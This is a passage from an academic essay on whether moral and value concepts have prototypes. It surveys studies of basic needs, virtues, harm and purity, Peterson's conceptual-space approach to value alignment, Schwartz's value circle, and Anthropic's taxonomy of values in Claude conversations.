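People tended to list the more typical items more often (a rank correlation of 0.67) and earlier (0.73). Air was an exception, since few people listed it but those who rated it ranked it third for typicality. Pölzler and Hannikainen suggest that this is because people think less about how to breathe than about what to eat. What people list is therefore an imperfect guide to what they consider central.

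A further 378 people, chosen to match the United Kingdom's adult population by age, sex and ethnicity, gave almost identical ratings, and the two sets of averages correlated at 0.99. The ratings also fell into three broad groups, which together explained 56% of the variation. Pölzler and Hannikainen interpret these groups as physical needs, needs connected with personal development, and social needs such as love and friends. All the participants were native English speakers in Britain or the United States.

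The last study timed 304 people as they judged, as quickly as they could, whether a word named a basic need. The words were the same 30 items, plus "champagne", "jewelry" and "enemies" as clear non-needs. People responded faster to more typical items, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between typicality and speed. They were slowest with words they disagreed about, such as "sex" and "employment", and generally faster with words that nearly everyone accepted or rejected. "Enemies" was an exception. About 96% of people rejected it, but they typically took more than a second, perhaps because the question seemed strange.

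People rate some even numbers as better examples than others, although "even number" has an exact definition, so the ratings alone would not be enough evidence against a definition here. The reaction times and the disagreement over borderline items make the case stronger. But the top of the rating scale stood both for a poor example and for something that is "not a member of this category at all", so the ratings mix typicality with membership, which Hampton was careful to separate. Their correlation of 0.97 with the proportion of people who accepted each item in the last study is therefore unsurprising.

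The results could also be explained if everyone used a classical definition with a single, vague condition, such as that a basic need is something people require to avoid serious harm. Going without water causes serious harm within days, while going without entertainment might or might not, depending on what counts as serious. People using this definition would rate water above entertainment, agree about water, and hesitate and disagree about entertainment. To rule this out, researchers would have to find out which features people use and show that no single one orders the items. Pölzler and Hannikainen did not ask about features, though they had begun follow-up work on the question. They say their results do not clearly favour prototypes over exemplars or theories.

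This experiment comes closest of all these to testing the category claim, that people decide what counts as a human value by its likeness to typical values. Basic needs are a category of goods, and several of the items, such as freedom, justice, love and respect, would be on many people's lists of values. But basic needs are still a different category from values, since water is the best example of a basic need and few people would call it a value.

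### Virtues and their examples

The Values in Action classification, a scheme from positive psychology, sorts 24 character strengths under six virtues. In *Mapping strengths into virtues*, Ruch and Proyer (2015) asked 70 experts (mostly philosophers, psychologists and theologians) and 41 other people to rate how good an example each strength is of each virtue, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very good). The researchers counted anything above 3.5 as an acceptable example.

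Of the 24 strengths, 23 reached that level for the virtue the scheme assigns them to, and nine scored above 5. People rated bravery the best example of courage, at 5.92, and fairness the best example of justice, at 5.86. Only humour fell short, scoring 2.47 for transcendence, the virtue the scheme assigns it to. People thought it a better example of humanity, at 3.96.

Many strengths belonged to more than one virtue. Forgiveness scored 3.71 for temperance, its assigned virtue, but 5.47 for humanity and 4.02 for justice. Leadership was an acceptable example of justice, courage and wisdom. Even fairness scored 4.41 for humanity. Assigning each strength to only one virtue hides this overlap, and Ruch and Proyer suggest allowing a strength to come under several.

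The theologians gave higher ratings on average (4.06) than the philosophers (2.91) or psychologists (2.73), and they considered each of the 24 strengths an acceptable example of both wisdom and humanity.

Ruch and Proyer gave participants short definitions of the virtues and told them to rely on these even where they disagreed with them. The ratings may therefore show how well each strength fits a written definition, rather than whether single value concepts such as courage and justice have better and worse examples. The same difficulty arises with even numbers. The study is better evidence that the virtues overlap, because participants rated the same strengths as good examples of several virtues even with the definitions in front of them.

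### Is harm the typical wrong?

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein have proposed a prototype for immorality as a whole. According to their theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act by how closely it fits a template in which an agent intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. Murder fits closely, while acts that seem less harmful or have no obvious victim fit less well and should seem less wrong. The theory concerns whole acts, so it bears on the claim about verdicts more directly than the studies of lying or needs do.

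The main challenge to this account comes from acts that people condemn as impure. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a story, written to be harmless, in which a brother and sister have safe, consensual and loving sex. People said it was wrong. When they mentioned possible harms, such as deformed children, the experimenter explained why these didn't apply. Many eventually ran out of reasons but did not change their minds. Haidt and other moral foundations theorists conclude that purity is a separate basis of moral judgment, alongside harm, fairness, loyalty and authority.

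In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022), Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues reply that purity is not a single thing. They reviewed how moral psychologists had defined and measured it in papers from 1990 to 2019, and found about nine meanings, ranging from respect for God to not eating disgusting things. Researchers have counted selling one's soul, keeping an untidy room and deliberately wearing clothes that don't match as violations of purity. Gray and colleagues think purity is much more mixed than other moral categories because psychologists have defined it by the absence of obvious harm to another person.

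Purity can be varied and still be a good category, since games are just as varied but are linked by overlapping similarities. If purity violations have only the absence of obvious harm in common, however, they don't have a family resemblance, because reading a newspaper does no obvious harm either. The nine meanings are psychologists' own, though, and the people they study may have a narrower idea of purity. Someone raised with strict rules about food and ritual washing could see a close resemblance between violations that look unrelated to an outsider.

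Gray and colleagues argue that people condemn impure acts because they perceive harm in them. In the anthropologist Richard Shweder's interviews, Brahmin Indians condemned a son who ate chicken soon after his father's death. Americans saw no victim, but the Brahmins believed that the meal stopped the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. The Brahmins also spoke of polluting the soul, so others read the same interviews as evidence of a separate concern with purity. Gray and colleagues also doubt that people accept the story of the brother and sister as harmless just because the experimenter says so.

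This defence is plausible for the father's soul, but it makes the theory harder to test. If harm covers anything a person believes to be damaging, even to a soul or the social order, a defender of the theory can find harm behind nearly any condemnation. People may also say an act is harmful because they already think it is wrong. A good test would measure how harmful people find an act before they judge whether it is wrong, then check whether changing their beliefs about the harm changes their verdict.

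### Remembered cases, theories and contexts

Even where the evidence favours typical examples, it does not show that people store a prototype. Gilbert Harman, Kelby Mason and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested in 2010 that moral judgments may rely on exemplars. Someone who calls a broken promise wrong would then be comparing it with broken promises she remembers. The results for lying and basic needs fit this account about as well, since exemplar models also favour typical cases. *Prototypes, exemplars, and theoretical & applied ethics* (Park, 2013) criticises philosophers for claiming without experimental support that moral concepts are prototypes or exemplars, but argues that they may be both.

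Park argues in *The Theory-Theory of Moral Concepts* that moral concepts can also contain theories, meaning general principles that explain why a person holds her more particular ones. For example, someone may think lying and stealing are wrong because she believes God forbids them. Her belief about God is then part of her theory of wrongness, while the rules against lying and stealing belong to her prototype.

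Park admits that no experiment has tested this directly, so he reinterprets existing ones. In one, Joshua Greene and colleagues asked people whether it is acceptable to smother a crying baby to save a group of villagers from soldiers. Some people also had to watch a stream of numbers and press a button at each 5. The extra task slowed people down when they chose to save the greater number, but not when they refused to kill. Park infers that the people who chose to save more lives were applying a utilitarian principle, which takes effort.

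In another experiment, a developer owns land polluted with toxic waste. In one version, he cleans up 40% of it and builds houses there. In another, he sells the land to a lesser-known developer, who builds houses without cleaning up any of it. People judged the first developer less unethical when he sold the land, although more waste remained. According to Park, they were applying a general principle that direct causes deserve more blame than indirect ones.

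Neither experiment distinguishes a theory from a prototype very well. "The agent did it himself" could be a heavily weighted feature of a typical wrong, and the developer who sold the land would lack it. Park also allows prototypes to contain moral principles such as "prevent harm", which makes the two accounts hard to distinguish. The slower answers about the baby are better evidence for reasoning of some kind, but counting lives takes time whether or not the person has a theory of why lives should be counted.

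Park describes an experiment on an invented tool that might serve as a model for a direct test of moral concepts. Emilie Lin and Gregory Murphy taught people about a "tuk", a stick with a noose for catching animals and a handle that protects the user's hand from bites. People still called it a tuk without the handle, but not without the noose, because then it couldn't catch anything. A researcher could teach people an unfamiliar moral custom in the same way, explain its purpose, and then remove one part at a time. If people stopped calling it the same custom only when it no longer served its purpose, counting features could not explain their judgments unless the purpose determined how much each feature counted.

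McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, doubt that moral categories have stable prototypes. They agree that to judge an act wrong is to put it in a category, but they think people form the category when they need it, as they do when deciding what to pack in a suitcase. Frequent travellers get quicker at this, and someone who has often called hitting and kicking wrong likewise comes to do so automatically, and may later group them under "causing harm". McHugh and colleagues think that what we call values may be very general habits of this kind. They also object to the harm template because they see it as an attempt to find an essence of morality.

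Part of their evidence comes from a study of basketballs. People were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading that someone used one when a boat sank than after reading that one was well worn. The situation changed which facts came to mind, and moral situations plausibly do the same. For example, a lie that covers for a colleague looks different if it was meant to give him time to confess. But everyone in the study presumably still thought the object was a basketball, so the experiment doesn't show that context changes what people put in a category.

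The near-perfect agreement between the two groups who rated basic needs is only weak evidence against McHugh and colleagues, because both groups answered the same questions in the same setting. A better test would ask the same people to rate how typical different wrongs are, once while imagining themselves as, say, a juror and once as a friend of the accused. Large changes in the ranking would be evidence against any fixed prototype.

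In 2013, Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman described another complication, which they called dual character concepts. A scientist typically runs experiments and publishes papers, but people also associate science with an ideal, such as the pursuit of truth. They can say that someone who does all the usual work but has no interest in the truth is a scientist in one sense but ultimately not a scientist. They can also call someone who has never worked in a laboratory a true scientist if she is committed to pursuing the truth.

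Some value concepts may well involve both typical behaviour and an ideal. A person who remembers birthdays, visits the sick and lends money has the typical features of a friend, but if he does it all for an inheritance, many people would say he is no true friend. If they were asked only how typical a friend he is, they would have to combine both judgments in one rating. To find out whether friendship has a prototype, a researcher would have to ask about the typical behaviour and the ideal separately, then see which one people follow when the two conflict.

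## Moral principles as regions around model cases

The experiments on lies and basic needs tested how well something fits a single concept. Many moral decisions involve several values, and someone has to work out which should decide the case. In 2018 the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed, as an answer to the value alignment problem, that autonomous systems could do this by comparing each new situation with model cases.

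Peterson combines Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike with cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces. A conceptual space is a geometric model in which things are points, distance stands for dissimilarity, and concepts are regions. The space of colours, for example, has dimensions for hue, strength and lightness. Ice blue is closer to light blue than to mahogany red, and "blue" is a region of the space.

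A few prototypes are enough to divide up a whole space, as Gärdenfors and Williams explain in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*. Every point x goes to the prototype p_i that is nearest to it, so the region around p_i is

c(p_i) = {x : d(p_i, x) ≤ d(p_j, x) for every j},

where d is distance. This division is called a Voronoi tessellation. With ordinary straight-line distance, every region is convex, which means that if two points belong to it, everything between them does too.

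### From judgments of similarity to regions

Peterson (2017), in *Moralens geometri*, applies this to five principles from the ethics of technology. Under the cost-benefit principle, an intervention is right only if its benefits exceed its costs by more than those of any alternative. The other principles also state what a right intervention must do:

- take reasonable precautions against uncertain but non-negligible threats (precaution)
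- avoid significant long-term depletion of resources (sustainability)
- avoid reducing people's independence, self-governance or freedom (autonomy)
- avoid unfair inequalities (fairness)

The method starts with a set of cases, which are short descriptions of a moral choice. Peterson had 583 of his students at Texas A&M University judge the moral similarity of pairs of cases. On a scale from 0 (full similarity) to 7 (none), the averages for ten cases ranged from 0.9 to 4.8.

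Peterson then used multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique that arranges the cases in two or three dimensions so that the distances between them match the judgments as closely as possible. He compares this to drawing a flat map of the earth, which always distorts some distances.

The next step is to choose a model case for each principle. One way is to pick a highly typical member of the category, a case in which hardly anyone doubts which principle applies. For example, 89.5% of the students applied the precautionary principle to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which went ahead despite warnings of a leak. The other way is to take the average position of all the cases to which most people apply the principle. This gives something more like a prototype, and there may be no real case at that position.

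Every other case then comes under the principle of its nearest model case. The following example uses three of Peterson's cases and invented coordinates. The new case, a city that installs surveillance cameras only in its poorest districts, is at (2, 1).

| Model case | Principle | Position | Distance from the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet censorship in China | Autonomy | (0, 0) | √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 |
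| Poor broadband access in rural North Dakota | Fairness | (6, 0) | √(4² + 1²) = 4.12 |
| The Challenger launch | Precaution | (0, 6) | √(2² + 5²) = 5.39 |

The cameras are nearest to the censorship case, so the autonomy principle applies to them. The boundary between autonomy and fairness runs halfway between their model cases, where the first coordinate is 3.

### Doing without a utility function

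Many approaches to alignment rely on a function that scores outcomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the common assumptions that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that a utility or reward function can represent those preferences. Such a function is hard to write when people have several goals that do not reduce to one another, because it has to fix how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. Peter Eckersley, of the Partnership on AI, argues that impossibility theorems in ethics appear to show that no formal definition of a good outcome for a population can respect all our strong intuitions.

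Peterson's method needs only judgments of similarity and a choice of model cases. Nobody has to specify how good each outcome is or how much fairness is worth relative to autonomy. Peterson leaves open whether some utility function would reproduce the method's results, but it matters to him that nobody has to write one before using the method.

This advantage is smaller for cases in the cost-benefit region, because applying the cost-benefit principle still requires adding up benefits and costs, which takes numbers much like utilities.

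### The test with engineering students

Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, tested whether people share a space of this kind. Of the 475 engineering students who completed the survey, they kept 392, excluding those who failed attention checks, misunderstood the instructions or admitted to making too little effort. The students read ten cases, two for each principle, and rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs. They also chose which of the five principles should apply to each case, or "none". One group of 173 chose the principles first, and the other 219 rated similarity first, before seeing the principles. The table shows what the second group chose.

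| Case | Intended principle | Chose it | Most common alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which car safety features to prioritise | Cost-benefit | 68% | Precaution, 22% |
| Costly cuts in carbon emissions | Cost-benefit | 55% | Sustainability, 27% |
| The Challenger launch | Precaution | 82% | None, 11% |
| Banning a solvent that may cause cancer | Precaution | 79% | Sustainability, 7% |
| A water reservoir in Florida | Sustainability | 76% | Cost-benefit, 10% |
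| Biofuels for transport | Sustainability | 76% | Cost-benefit, 14% |
| Internet censorship in China | Autonomy | 81% | Fairness, 11% |
| Texas overriding a city's ban on fracking | Autonomy | 78% | Fairness, 10% |
| Rural broadband access | Fairness | 66% | Cost-benefit, 14% |
| A SpaceX launchpad beside a village | Fairness | 59% | Autonomy, 23% |

Both groups chose the intended principle more often than any other for every case. When Verheyen and Peterson averaged the similarity ratings and mapped them in three dimensions, the two cases for each principle were close together, even for students who had not yet seen the principles. But in two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases were mixed together.

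Individual students agreed much less. Any two students' ratings correlated at only .29 on average in the first group and .23 in the second. About 9% of students assigned all ten cases as the researchers intended, but the average student matched the researchers on about seven.

The averaged ratings had a reliability of .99, but this is compatible with low agreement between individuals. For n people whose ratings correlate at r on average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of their average:

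reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula gives .99 for 173 people with a correlation of .29, and .97 for 86 people. Verheyen and Peterson also found a reliability of .97 when they used only half the students. They infer that the reliability is not just a product of large numbers, but 86 people is still enough to produce it at that correlation. The high reliability means that another large group from the same course would probably produce nearly the same averages, however much its members disagreed.

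The map also depended on having two model cases per principle. Verheyen and Peterson formed all 32 possible sets with one case for each principle, and checked whether the real ratings fitted a map better than shuffled ratings did. In the large majority of sets, they could not show a better fit. Five cases give only ten distances, so this test could have missed a real pattern. But the result suggests that most of the structure in the full map comes from the closeness of the paired cases. That is a problem for Peterson's proposal, because the boundaries between principles depend on the longer distances between cases of different principles.

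The researchers had selected all ten cases as model cases, so they did not test whether people judge a new case by the principle of its nearest model case. In Peterson's earlier data, most students chose the principle of the region that a case fell in, except for two precaution cases, which fell in the regions for sustainability and fairness. But he had calculated the positions of the model cases from the students' own choices, which made a good match more likely.

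### Similar in what respect?

In a review of Peterson's book *The Ethics of Technology*, published under the same title, Shrader-Frechette objects that it makes no sense to ask how morally similar two cases are without saying in what respect. One person might compare them by the risk of catastrophe and another by fairness. They would both use the term "moral similarity" but mean different things by it, so there would be little reason to average their answers. Lokhorst (2018), in a review of the book titled *Martin Peterson*, raises the same objection and lists more than a hundred virtues that people could use for the comparison. The objection is a moral version of the point that any two things are alike in endless ways.

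Part of this objection conflicts with the data. If each person's idea of moral similarity were unrelated to anyone else's, Chinese censorship and a Texan dispute about fracking would probably not have ended up side by side. Verheyen and Peterson also fitted a model that stretches or shrinks the dimensions of a common space, using separate weights for each student. If a student's ratings had been unrelated to that space, the student's weights would have been near zero, but no student's were.

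Still, correlations of .23 and .29 are low enough that people could be emphasising different things. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, since making 45 comparisons is tedious. Asking the same students again some weeks later, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did with everyday categories, would help show whether Shrader-Frechette is right that they have different ideas of moral similarity.

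Shrader-Frechette's criticism of the case descriptions seems harder to answer. She argues that they leave out most of the relevant facts and so steer people towards one principle. For instance, the book's description of a climate case covers the rise in emissions but not that poor countries will suffer most from rich countries' past emissions. A reader who knew this might well have chosen fairness instead of sustainability.

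The cases in the 2020 study have a similar problem. The fracking case mentions the "independence, self-governance and freedom" of property owners, which nearly repeats the survey's definition of the autonomy principle. Both cost-benefit cases contain dollar figures. Students could have paired these cases by their wording, although the researchers tried to avoid surface similarities and told students to ignore them. A fairer test would use cases written by people who did not know the five principles.

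Peterson reports that 240 philosophers judged similarity almost as his students did, but agreement was weaker among the philosophers in at least one case. According to Shea's (2019) review of the book, *The Ethics of Technology*, only 41% of them applied the sustainability principle to a climate case that Peterson treats as a model case for it.

Lokhorst also asks why there should be five principles. Any set of model cases divides up the whole space, so the method could be applied just as easily with four principles or six, and the geometry alone would not show that one was missing. Shrader-Frechette thinks informed consent is missing. The students in the 2020 study chose "none" only 3 to 4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete because the researchers had picked the cases to fit the list.

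Verheyen and Peterson argue that a single principle could not explain their results. They say that people who followed only one principle would rate two cases as fully alike if both satisfied it and as completely different if only one did, but the actual ratings were less extreme. But following a single principle does not require such all-or-nothing ratings. A utilitarian, who thinks that only total welfare matters, could still find two minor harms more alike than a minor harm and a disaster.

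### Overlapping regions

With one model case per principle, the boundaries are sharp and a single principle governs every case that is not on a boundary. Additional model cases can make the regions overlap. Suppose the launchpad, at (4, 1), is a second model case for fairness, and the fracking dispute, at (1, 0), is a second model case for autonomy. The cameras are 2.00 from the launchpad and 1.41 from the fracking dispute.

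Verheyen and Peterson suggest drawing the boundaries once for every way of choosing one model case per principle, and counting how often a case falls under each. For the cameras there are four combinations:

| Model case for autonomy | Model case for fairness | Principle for the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship (2.24) | Broadband (4.12) | Autonomy |
| Censorship (2.24) | Launchpad (2.00) | Fairness |
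| Fracking (1.41) | Broadband (4.12) | Autonomy |
| Fracking (1.41) | Launchpad (2.00) | Autonomy |

The autonomy principle therefore applies to a degree of 0.75 and the fairness principle to a degree of 0.25. These degrees depend heavily on which model cases someone has collected, and they are bound to be coarse with so few cases. The overlap also depends on the counting procedure. If a system compared the cameras with all the model cases at once, the fracking dispute would be nearest and only autonomy would apply. The system would then work like an exemplar model in which only the closest remembered case counts.

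The earlier example of dividing pay gives another reason to use several model cases. The nearest-case rule sorts all four divisions correctly with two fair and two unfair model cases, but not with one of each.

### From a principle to a decision

Peterson's regions group situations by the value at stake in them, so a model case for a value need not be an act that respects it. His model case for autonomy, for example, is a government censoring the internet. The regions are therefore evidence about when people think of fairness or autonomy, rather than about which acts they consider fair.

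To decide what to do, someone must still apply the principle. Students who agree that fairness is the issue at the launchpad may disagree about whether SpaceX must compensate the villagers, who have to evacuate during launches. They need to know how much the villagers lose and which inequalities are unfair. Shrader-Frechette complains that words such as "unfair", "reasonable" and "significant" leave the hard questions open. Peterson could add model cases of reasonable and unreasonable precautions, and do the same for the other principles, but he would need a new set of similarity judgments for each of these words.

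The principles also state only what an act must do to be right. If several options all avoid unfair inequalities, the fairness principle does not determine which to choose.

Where regions overlap, Peterson holds that an act can be right to some degree and wrong to some degree. Shrader-Frechette reads him as saying that when people disagree in this way, an agent may choose at random among the options, provided that each conflicting principle is given due weight. She objects that halting climate change does not become somewhat wrong because a fossil-fuel company appeals to costs while a climate scientist appeals to fairness. Her objection seems right, because one side may have the better argument.

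Peterson hoped to avoid vague talk of weighing principles against one another, but Shea finds that the weighing returns when people disagree about which model case is most similar. Verheyen and Peterson concede that their account leaves out the weighing itself, and that similarity judgments describe a situation after people have done it. When a student decides that the cameras are more like censorship than like poor broadband access, she has already given the loss of freedom more weight than the inequality between districts. A machine using the method would have to predict such judgments for situations nobody had rated. Even if it predicted them correctly, it would still have to assume, as Verheyen and Peterson acknowledge, that people's judgments of moral similarity are reasonably accurate.

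## Lists and maps of human values from psychology and from AI conversations

Peterson chose his five principles himself, and his geometry could not show whether one was missing. Psychologists have instead tried to build value taxonomies, which are evidence-based lists or maps of the values people report or express. If a good enough taxonomy existed, AI developers could point to it when asked what "human values" means, and perhaps nobody would need a definition.

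### How Schwartz makes his map

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz produced the best-known taxonomy. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* recounts that he started from Milton Rokeach's 1970s survey, in which people ranked 18 life goals and, separately, 18 ways of behaving. In Schwartz's own survey, people rate how important each of 56 or 57 items is as a guiding principle in their lives. Each item names a value and briefly explains it, such as "wealth" (material possessions). A later questionnaire describes a series of people, and respondents say how much each one is like them.

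Researchers then calculate how strongly the items correlate. Two items have a high correlation if people who care more than average about one also tend to care more than average about the other. Multidimensional scaling, the technique Peterson used on judgments of similarity, turns these correlations into a map. If researchers first standardise the ratings, so that every item has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance between items i and j depends only on their correlation r_ij:

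d_ij = √(2(1 − r_ij))

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0 gives 1.41, and a correlation of −1 gives 2.

Suppose, as an invented example, that achievement and benevolence correlate at −1, self-direction and conformity also correlate at −1, and every other pair of these four values correlates at 0. The distances match those of a square with sides of 1.41 and diagonals of 2, so the four values lie on a circle with the opposed pairs facing each other. Other correlations might not produce a circle. If all six were equal, no flat map could fit them, because four points in a plane can't all be the same distance apart.

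With real correlations, the computer preserves only the order of the distances, as closely as possible. Researchers then draw lines on the map around the items that, according to the theory, express the same value.

Distance means something different on this map than in Peterson's space. Wealth and authority are close because the same people tend to care about both, not because anyone judges them to be alike. Nobody rates how typical each value is, either, so the map is no evidence for or against the claim that people recognise values by their likeness to typical ones.

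### Ten values, or nineteen

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten values by the goals that motivate them and arranges them in a circle. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into nineteen values.

| Value | Goal | Parts in the list of nineteen |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
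| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | (undivided) |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | (undivided) |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | (undivided) |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal; face |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break rules | Rules; interpersonal; humility |
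| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | (undivided) |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The circle runs roughly in the order of the table, and universalism is next to self-direction. According to Schwartz, neighbouring values are compatible because acting on one tends to serve the other. For example, someone who seeks success is likely to gain authority too. Opposite values conflict because acting on one tends to obstruct the other, as when the pursuit of success leaves no time for people who need help. Schwartz (2022) describes such conflicts as near-universal.

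The map is only indirect evidence that values conflict. Values on opposite sides of it need only be less positively correlated than neighbouring ones. A person can therefore rate both achievement and benevolence highly and pursue both without much trouble, as a good doctor probably does.

### How well the circle recurs

Schwartz reports this structure in samples from 67 nations. For the 2012 study, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 6,059 people in ten countries, about two thirds of them students, and made a separate map for each of 15 samples. They could divide all 15 maps into four broad groups of values (openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence), and 13 of the maps into the original ten values. On average, 17.8 of the nineteen values formed their own region on a map.

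The predicted order was wrong in one place. The theory puts universalism next to self-direction, and benevolence between universalism and conformity. In all 15 samples, universalism and benevolence were reversed, although in three of them the tolerance part of universalism stayed next to self-direction.

The researchers made some choices that favoured the theory. They dropped nine of their 57 items after looking at the same data, and they counted a value as having its own region even if the region included a stray item from another value. They also started the scaling program from the predicted circle. The starting point probably made little difference, since a neutral start gave very similar results and the program still moved benevolence and universalism out of their predicted places.

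None of the ten countries was in Africa, Latin America or East Asia. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later gave a version of the questionnaire to 9,590 people in China and found that it consistently measures the nineteen values and the four broad groups.

Factor analysis is a harder test than scaling because it checks whether the items for each value group together and separate from the rest. *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values* (2009) notes that many scaling studies had confirmed the theory, but early factor analyses separated the ten values poorly. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers using the 21 items in the European Social Survey could distinguish only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring ones. The evidence is strong for the four broad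 groups and weaker for any particular number of values within them.

### Cuts in a continuum

Schwartz's theory predicts that neighbouring values will be hard to separate. When he introduced it in 1992, he wrote that the differences between values are continuous and that his "theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary". He and his colleagues later compared the values to the colours on a colour wheel.

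The move from ten values to nineteen shows how the boundaries between values can change. The researchers separated "face", or keeping up one's public image, from items that used to count towards power, and found that it fits better under security. They also separated humility from the items for tradition, and it fits better under conformity. Concern for reputation could therefore move from one value to another even if people cared about it just as they had before.

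Schwartz and colleagues judge a way of dividing values by how well it helps explain and predict other things. For example, a study in Italy, Spain and Germany found that people who valued the security of society tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, while valuing personal security did not predict this. This is a good reason to separate the two values when studying attitudes to immigration. Wittgenstein similarly pointed out that people can draw a boundary for a special purpose. A developer who wants to guide a machine might need different boundaries from a psychologist who wants to predict opinions.

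Schwartz is much less relaxed about the edge of the whole category. Before listing any values, he gives five features that he says all values have:

- they are beliefs tied to emotion
- they refer to desirable goals
- they transcend specific actions and situations
- they serve as standards for judging actions, people and events
- people rank them by importance

*A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* gives a sixth feature, that values guide action. Together, the six features are close to a classical definition of "human value", which the category lacks on a family-resemblance account.

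Schwartz's definition helps separate values from other things. Critics objected that Rokeach's "happiness" and "inner harmony" are emotional states, while values are broad goals. But it is unclear how far a goal must reach beyond particular situations to count as a value. Being tidy is a narrower goal than being free, yet "clean" is on Schwartz's survey. His conditions can be strict in form and still leave borderline cases, as can the condition that a basic need is something people require to avoid serious harm.

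### Why other lists differ

Moral foundations theory has a different list: care (or harm), fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of cross-cultural research, found 34 articles that used Schwartz's values and 10 that used moral foundations.

The lists differ mainly because they answer different questions. Schwartz asks what people want to guide their lives, so he includes pleasure, excitement and success. Moral foundations theorists ask what people consider when they judge something right or wrong. People rarely condemn someone for leading a dull life, so excitement is not one of the foundations.

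The two lists classify some of the same concerns differently. Schwartz separates concern for people close to oneself from concern for everyone, so helping a sister expresses benevolence and helping a stranger expresses universalism. Both would count as care on the other list. Neglecting an injured stranger and cheating a stranger both go against Schwartz's universalism, but on the other list the first is a failure of care and the second a failure of fairness. Schwartz's classification would be more useful for studying how far people's concern extends, and the other for studying kinds of wrongdoing.

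Lists also differ in how finely they divide values. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* finds parallels to many of Schwartz's values among its own motive groups. But it criticises an older list for putting love, friendship, support, acceptance and the safety of loved ones under one heading, because its own analysis spreads them across at least five groups.

### Values in conversations with an AI system

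In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a taxonomy from conversations instead of questionnaires. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in February 2025. To exclude factual questions, they used a language model to select the conversations that called for subjective judgment, which left 308,210.

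"Values in the Wild" defined an AI value as a normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and summarised each value in one to four words. It counted both the values that Claude stated in the conversation and those that Claude's choices implied. If a user complained that a job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the suggestion could count as "personal agency". It counted users' values only when they expressed them directly, mainly to protect their privacy. A user who wanted a family reunion to strengthen family bonds would be credited with "family bonds", but not with "economic inclusivity" for mentioning the cost of a resort.

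This produced 3,307 different AI values and 2,483 human values. The researchers sorted only the AI values into a hierarchy. A program grouped labels with similar meanings, a language model named the groups, and people edited the names and descriptions. The hierarchy had 266 groups at the lowest level, 26 at the next and five at the top.

| Top-level cluster | Share of all AI value mentions | What it covers |
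|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality and getting things done |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Rigour, logic and the growth of knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, respect and community |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, autonomy and self-expression |

The researchers set the program in advance to produce five clusters, so the number five is not a finding. The program also put each group under a single parent, which hides overlaps like those Ruch and Proyer found among the virtues.

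Huang and colleagues say that all of Schwartz's values seem to have an equivalent in their taxonomy, but the match is loose. They pair his "stimulation" with intellectual curiosity, among other things, while Schwartz lists curiosity under self-direction.

Their method measures the values expressed in a conversation, which may differ from the values anyone holds. When Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, religious devotion shapes the text, but the researchers doubt that this makes devotion one of Claude's values. The same caution applies to users. The value they expressed most often was "authenticity", in 3.8% of the conversations, and it came up most in marketing copy, fiction and career materials. A novelist's request for authentic dialogue shows much less about how she wants to live than about her novel.

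Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations and accepted the results in 98.8% of cases for AI values and 93.8% for human values. They could see the model's answers while judging them, and nobody measured whether the reviewers agreed. The extraction used a Claude model on Claude's own conversations, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model might be predisposed to find helpfulness.

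### Values for AI tools

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, tried to extend Schwartz's scheme to cover what people want from AI. They reviewed 411 papers on alignment, collected the values these papers studied, matched those they could to Schwartz's ten, and put the rest in a new group called "Desired Values for AI Tools". Its two parts are usability, which includes accessibility and adaptability, and human-likeness, which includes transparency, autonomy and awareness.

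The extended list is useful as a checklist because gaps in the research would be hard to see without a list from outside the field. For example, none of the 411 papers examined loyalty, health or protecting the environment.

The additions are less convincing as human values. Shen and colleagues quote Schwartz's definition of a value, and usability hardly meets it, because people want usability in a tool but seldom live by it. Transparency is an odd example of human-likeness, since other people's reasons are often hard to see. The researchers also collected no ratings of the new values, so nobody knows whether or where they would fall on the circle.

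### What a taxonomy leaves to be decided

Researchers need a rule for what to include in a taxonomy before they can collect data. Scaling gives any item that people rate a place on the map, including "owning a blue car", so being on the map doesn't make something a value. Schwartz's survey includes even doubtful examples of values, such as wealth, obedience and cleanliness, because he and his predecessors chose them.

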